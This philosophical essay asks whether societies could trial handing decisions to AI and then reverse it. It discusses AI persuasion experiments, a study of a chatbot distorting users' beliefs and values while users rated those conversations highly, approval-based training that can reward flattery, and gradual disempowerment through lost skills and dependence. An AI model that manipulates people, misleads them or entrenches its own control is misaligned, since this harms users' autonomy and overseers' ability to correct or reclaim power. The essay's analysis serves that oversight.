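Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges by arguing that they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". An employer who enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out passes this test if the workers are later glad of the money. They would have wanted money in old age anyway, so the nudge probably did not create the preference they use to judge it.

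A government might likewise have AI manage everyone's money and medical care unless they opt out. Five years later, most people might be glad, but partly because they had lost interest in making such decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew would replace this test with his weighted sum when a nudge may transform people.

This is an improvement, because approval that the nudge produced no longer decides the matter alone. With equal weights and the ratings above, delegation would win only if F exceeded 11, which is impossible if ratings are capped at 10. But if the present self's weight fell to 0.4, F = 10 would be enough. Someone has to choose that weight, and a government that wants its nudge to pass has a reason to choose a low one.

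### How much AI changes people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

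Conversations with AI typically lasted 15 minutes or less and moved opinions about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

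In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the influence faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a referendum, where an opinion only has to last until polling day, or about a system that people talk to every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

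The experiments also differ from the citizen's case. The participants were paid volunteers, the persuaders were strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Changing someone's view of a policy is easier than changing her core values. The results make it credible that AI could sway a vote on the plan, but they do not show that it could make someone stop caring about self-government.

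### When users approve of being misled

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in ordinary use of Claude. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for any that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

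Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The share of conversations with at least a moderate risk of any kind ranged from under 1 per cent in software development to about 8 per cent in relationships and lifestyle. In many of these, users asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or what to say next, and accepted its answer.

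The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found users adopting false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The team found no case in the December sample where a user's value judgements had clearly become inauthentic. But they could detect harm only if it showed in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may never notice, let alone tell the chatbot.

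In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Approval therefore seems least informative when the person does not know that anything has gone wrong.

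Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes, that people who rate conversations may be unusual, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some of the approval may also come from a sincere wish to defer. The widow who hands over her savings, for example, might rightly rate a decisive answer highly.

### Training on the approval that AI produces

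Developers have often trained AI systems on people's ratings. A common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward the main system for answers the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that flatter them or decide for them, training can encourage such answers without anyone intending it.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. For each, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one the preference model scored highest. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged such answers.

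Over a longer period, the people who give the ratings may change too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI systems learn from human behaviour that earlier systems have influenced. Developers can keep old data or remove text that AI wrote, but this does not tell them what people today would have wanted without AI. If surveys found that citizens agreed with their AI government more each year, this could be because the system had learned what they wanted or because their preferences had shifted towards what it did.

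### Which changes should count?

Parents, teachers and friends shape everybody's values, so a person who ignored every preference with an outside cause would have nothing left to judge by. Anyone who proposes a test that rejects approval produced by AI has to explain why it does not also reject approval produced by an ordinary upbringing.

One test counts a change in someone's values only if the person reached it through reasons. A citizen who comes to favour AI judges because they convict fewer innocent people would pass, but one who favours them because the news always shows them alongside smiling families would not. Taken literally, this test would reject most of what people learn as children, since a three-year-old learns to share long before she can follow an argument for sharing. A better version would count a value if the person can now defend it and would revise it in response to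 good objections.

This test lets approval shaped by ordinary moral education count, but it is a weak defence against AI persuasion, which often works by giving reasons. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments received many claims and could not reliably tell which were false. Even if all of a system's claims were true, they could mislead people by leaving out other facts. To use the test, the citizen needs another source to check the system's claims against.

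Another test is whether she would still endorse the change if she knew what had caused it. Edelman and colleagues similarly want AI systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. Values learned from upbringing often pass this test, since a woman who learns that she values honesty because her parents praised it will usually go on valuing it. But a man who learns that his contempt for foreigners came from invented newspaper stories may give it up.

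But the old clown knew what his father had done and blessed him for it. A process that also changes the standards by which people reflect can pass this test however bad it was. Knowing the cause may not undo its effect either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Someone also has to tell the citizen how the system influenced her, and under the permanent plan that would be up to the system.

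A person might instead count only changes produced by a process that her earlier self accepted. Daniel, who wanted to lose his urge to gamble, could accept a treatment that removed it. A student can accept that university will change what she cares about, without knowing how. This test doesn't depend on the changed self's judgement, so the clown's gratitude is irrelevant. But no baby accepts her upbringing. One could exempt young children, because they have no settled values to override and somebody has to raise them. That exemption would be troubling under the permanent plan, because it would also cover every child the system brought up.

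People may also accept a process too easily, because they misunderstand it or because the same AI persuaded them to. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that users may unknowingly take on a system's values by treating its advice as neutral information. Nobody can accept an influence she hasn't noticed. The test is also too strict for changes that happen by chance. If a man loses a prejudice after a foreign family moves in next door, the change still seems to count even though he never agreed to it.

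The best general test seems to be whether people still approve of their values when they know what caused them, because this explains why most people can keep the values their parents gave them. When someone deliberately tries to change adults, it is reasonable to require that those adults also agreed beforehand. A trial could meet both requirements for volunteers if independent researchers told them how the system had influenced them. A majority vote could not meet the requirement of prior agreement for people who voted against.

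The comparison with education is also weaker for the permanent plan than it first appears. A pupil usually has parents and friends who disagree with her teachers, and as an adult she can read other books and decide that the teachers were wrong. Under the plan, one system would influence her schooling, her news and the figures on its own performance. A closer comparison is a dictatorship that runs both the schools and the newspapers, where few outsiders take the government's approval ratings at face value.

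### Why objections tell us more than approval

Approval that a system has influenced is still evidence that the system is good, but weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a citizen thinks AI government is equally likely to turn out well or badly. If it turns out well, 95 per cent of people will approve of it. If it turns out badly and does not influence opinion, 20 per cent will. She then asks one person at random, who approves. The probability that it has turned out well rises from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent.

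Now suppose the system can influence opinion so that 80 per cent of people approve even when it governs badly. The same answer raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent, while an objection lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever most people would approve of good and bad government alike, approval is weak evidence of which one they have, and an objection is much stronger evidence.

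People running a trial should therefore pay particular attention to those who object, including those who left early, and should protect them from any pressure from the system. Some will object for bad reasons, as a judge might if she misses her status. But if the system has every opportunity to win people over and a large minority still wants control back, that is a strong reason to end the trial.

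## Whether small steps avoid the problem

A trial is easier to end if it has not gone far, so a country might hand over its decisions a few at a time. An AI system could time the traffic lights in the first year, schedule hospital appointments in the second and draft routine court judgments in the third. The citizen would only have to decide on the next step, rather than on a whole new way of life, and she would already know what the earlier steps were like.

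### Easing in

Ullmann-Margalit suggested breaking big decisions into reversible steps, and gives two examples. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man can live with him first, to get a sense of the life and of who she would be as his wife. An academic with an offer from a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, then perhaps spend a year there with her family, before deciding. By then, the choice may no longer feel like a big decision. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* lists the same strategy, as "testing the waters", for choices that are hard to reverse.

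Taking small steps answers much of Paul's argument. Someone who has lived with her partner for a year has a fair idea of what the second year would be like, so she can give it an approximate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love as growing in this way. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does having coffee or, later, dinner. But decades later, the couple have an intimacy that neither could have imagined at the start, and they want different things from life than they did then.

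Small steps also catch mistakes. *Second-Order Decisions*, a chapter on how people simplify their choices, recommends them to anyone who lacks reliable information and fears unexpected harm. It describes computer experiments in which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to solve a simulated region's problems with measures such as drilling wells and immunising children. Most participants caused disasters because they overlooked how one measure would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps and watched what happened. This is good evidence for introducing AI into courts and hospitals slowly. But Dörner's participants judged the region from outside, whereas the citizen would live in the country she was judging.

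### The self-torturer

A series of sensible steps can end somewhere nobody would have chosen to go. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, the dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and the man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try every setting. He must then return to the one he was on and either stay there or receive $10,000 for moving up by one. He can never permanently go back down.

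Each week, moving up one setting seems sensible because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. At setting 1,000, he has $10 million and is in terrible pain. As White (2017) describes the case, he would gladly return all the money to turn the device off. He prefers every setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are circular.

One reply is that the man's circular preferences are irrational and he should revise them. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find this unsatisfying without an account of what is wrong with the preferences, since most people like money and dislike agony. Arntzenius and McCarthy offer such an account. Suppose the man first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise,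 but call the next setting "slightly painful" only 96 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, even though he can't feel the difference when he compares the two. At some point the extra pain will outweigh another $10,000, and he should stop there.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and that the same puzzle arises when harm doesn't build up. If each cigarette carries the same small, separate chance of causing cancer, the thousandth is no more dangerous than the first. A smoker who thinks one cigarette is worth the risk will think so every time, though she would never accept the risk of smoking them all.

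MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, defends going all the way to 1,000, because if the man stopped at any lower setting, he would be worse off by his own preferences than if he had moved up one more. This is hard to accept, because at 1,000 the man would pay everything he has gained to be back at the start.

Quinn thought that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it, even though moving up once more will look better when he gets there. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) also denies that he should always follow his preference between the settings in front of him. In later work she argues that a person can judge some outcomes acceptable and others unacceptable even when his preferences form a loop. This seems the most useful reply. Perhaps no setting is exactly the right place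 to stop, but stopping at 150 with $1.5 million and a mild ache is clearly better than going on to 1,000.

The puzzle depends on the man being unable to go back. If he could return the money and switch off the device at any time, turning it up would do him little lasting harm. The puzzle is therefore a problem for the strategy of small steps only if the steps turn out to be less reversible than they looked.

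Reversing partway can also go badly. *Dynamic Choice* discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. If neither obeying nor refusing is better, Abraham can reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But he has then damaged Isaac's trust for nothing, and would have done better to stay home. A country could similarly dismiss half its judges to make way for AI courts, and then reverse the decision.

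### When the chooser changes with each step

The self-torturer wants the same things throughout. He never comes to like the pain, so at setting 1,000 he knows that something has gone wrong. *Dynamic Choice* deliberately sets aside people whose concerns change so much that they no longer have lasting aims they could fail to achieve, and the citizen may become such a person.

Suppose AI makes 20 per cent of the important decisions in her life, and she would accept 30 per cent but no more. Each time she gets used to a new share, she becomes willing to accept another 10 percentage points. If each step takes a year, AI will make all her important decisions after eight years. She will have agreed to every step, although at the beginning she would have rejected the last seven. Unlike the self-torturer, she may never reach a point where she would pay to go back.

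The couple who fell in love also gradually came to want things they hadn't wanted before, and nobody thinks they made a mistake. So the citizen's gradual change does not by itself show that she made one. Good cases differ from bad ones partly because the people in them could have left along the way and had outside friends and experiences to judge by.

### Deliberate steps and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit says that a person drifts when she knows she is making decisions but does not realise that any of them is big. She can see only afterwards that together they determined the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can become locked into a career or a marriage as their commitment gradually increases, without ever definitely deciding on it. Janis and Mann also report a study which found that lawbreakers often enter a life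 of crime the same way. Ullmann-Margalit adds that drifting can involve self-deception, when a person ignores signs that she has started on a course she cannot reverse.

Two countries could take the same steps, one deliberately and the other by drifting. Suppose both let an AI system draft court judgments. One country treats this as the possible beginning of an AI judiciary, decides which cases human judges must keep, and sets a date to review the results. The other buys the software to clear a backlog, renews the contract because the software works, and later stops replacing judges who retire. After eight years, AI might decide most cases in both countries, but only the first would have considered whether it wanted that.

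Sellers have a reason to encourage drifting. *Second-Order Decisions* observes that advertisers offer trial subscriptions because they know people prefer to start without a commitment. A company that hoped to run the courts might likewise begin by giving judges free drafting software.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a gradual handover would include some distinct decisions. AI systems could do much of a country's work and take part in its social life, but they would not be in charge until people gave them control of the legal system. This is true of formal power, and that decision would be a good time for public debate. But a judge who signs every AI draft without reading it has already given up control of her cases, without any new law. By the time anyone proposed a law to hand over the courts, it might only confirm what they were already doing.

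### A trial that changes its judge

The earlier trial calculation gave the trial an expected utility of 3, compared with 0 for refusal and −2 for the permanent plan. It assumed that citizens would recognise a bad result and end the trial. Suppose instead that, if the result is bad, there is a chance *q* that the trial itself has led them to approve of it. They then carry on and get −10, minus 1 for running the trial, which makes −11. The expected utility becomes:

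0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × [(1 − *q*) × (−1) + *q* × (−11)] = 3 − 6*q*

| Chance that citizens come to approve a bad result (*q*) | Value of the trial | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Better than refusal |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | Better than refusal |
| 1/2 | 0 | Equal to refusal |
| 5/6 | −2 | Equal to the permanent plan |
| 1 | −3 | Worse than both |

The trial is better than refusal only if *q* is below one half. If *q* is 1, the trial is even worse than the permanent plan, because people bear the burden of running it and then keep the arrangement whatever happens. These figures use the values citizens have beforehand. The result would not be bad at all by their later values, so someone who gave those values weight would calculate differently.

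Splitting the trial into small steps does not necessarily make *q* small. Suppose a country takes ten steps, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of winning people over to the arrangement whether or not it is good. The chance that at least one step does this is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent, which is enough to make refusal better. As with the cigarettes, someone who looked only at the next step would see a risk of 7 per cent.

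Nobody can measure *q* for a national trial yet, because the experiments on AI persuasion tested single conversations, not five years of news and advice from the same system. A government could lower *q* by keeping the news, the schools and the statistics office out of the trial.

### How the way back can close

Citizens might also see that the result is bad but be unable to change it. Writers on AI call one version of this worry gradual disempowerment. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, people slowly lose their share of resources and their access to power as AI systems take control of more institutions. Bentham's Bulldog would welcome a similar process if the systems were morally scrupulous, but the loss of control would still matter to anyone who wants to be able to reverse the process.

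Lost skills are one way this could happen. Courts that use AI drafts need fewer junior lawyers, so fewer people learn to weigh evidence and write a judgment. After fifteen years, when the older judges have retired, the law may still allow the courts to stop using the system, but hardly anyone may be left who can try a complicated fraud case without it.

Competition can keep a country from turning back even if it has the skills to do so. If foreign firms let AI systems set their prices and sign contracts within seconds, a firm that goes back to waiting for a manager's approval may lose its customers. Every firm might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

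People would also come to depend on AI control. Once one AI system runs hospital bookings, pensions and the electricity supply, switching it off would hurt people immediately, while the benefits of governing themselves might take years to appear. Politicians facing an election soon would have strong reason to wait. And if most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of wages, a government would have less to lose by ignoring workers who wanted to return to human control.

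This risk adds to the risk of changed values. Suppose that *q* is 0.3, and that even when people still recognise a bad result, there is a 0.4 chance that they can't reverse it. They then escape a bad result with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and get stuck with it with probability 0.58. The trial is worth 3 − 6 × 0.58 = −0.48, so refusal is better, though the trial would be better than refusal if there were only one of these risks.

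All this could happen quickly. Suppose an AI company's own model led 1 per cent of its research projects in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. The company would not have ceded control, but a committee that met every January would have missed the entire rise. At that speed, a five-year trial might end with a very different system from the one people had agreed to test.

### What checkpoints would need

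A checkpoint is a planned moment at which people decide whether to continue, stop or go back. The self-torturer already has one every week. He can try all the settings, so he knows where the dial leads, but each week he can only choose whether to move up by one setting. At a useful checkpoint, citizens would reconsider everything they had handed over to AI since the beginning, and would be able to take all of it back.

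They would also need to set some limits in advance. *Second-Order Decisions* recommends rules for cases where small choices add up to harm, such as a smoker's rule of smoking only after dinner. It suggests that a presumption, which people can set aside for a good reason, sometimes works better. A country might presume that only human judges may send people to prison, and require a special vote to change this. A clear line like that is easier to defend than a limit of 37 per cent of cases, because nobody could explain why 38 per cent would be too many.

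Quinn held that a plan still binds a person if it was reasonable and he correctly foresaw the later facts, including what he would later want. Citizens can't foresee all of this about life under AI, so they may have good reason to revise their limits. But they know that the trial might change them. They could therefore write down beforehand what they would count as a failure, and let people who had not lived under the system, such as residents of towns outside the trial, take part in any revision.

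The people who check the system also need to be able to disagree with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that a human needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest what the system produces, and that formally keeping her involved is not enough. A judge who has to approve sixty drafts a day lacks the time to contest them, and she lacks the incentive if her court loses funding when she causes delays. A government could test how well judges check by planting wrong judgments among the drafts and counting how many they catch.

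Staying able to reverse the change takes practice. A country could run its courts without the system for one month every year. If the backlog tripled, people would learn how dependent they had become while they could still train more judges. This would make the trial more burdensome, but it could easily be worth it. The trial is worth 4 − *c* − 6*s*, where *c* is the burden of running it and *s* is the chance of getting stuck with a bad result. With *c* at 1 and *s* at 0.5, it is worth nothing. If yearly practice raised *c* to 2 but cut *s* to 0.2, the trial would be worth 0.8.

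Because delegation might increase quickly, the timing of reviews should depend on how much people have handed over as well as on the calendar. If the imagined AI company had held a review each time its model's share of projects rose by five percentage points, it would have held five between February and August. For the reviewers to keep up, each review would have had to finish before the share could rise again.

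A country cannot cede control reversibly, however many steps it takes. A woman who lives with a man before marrying him can still divorce him, but people can't undo the step that removes their power to take control back from AI. Everything they learned from the earlier steps, they learned while they could still stop. If they are proceeding deliberately, they can recognise that step as a big decision and refuse to take it, but if they are drifting, they may take it without noticing, for example when the last judge who could manage without the system retires, and only find out years later.
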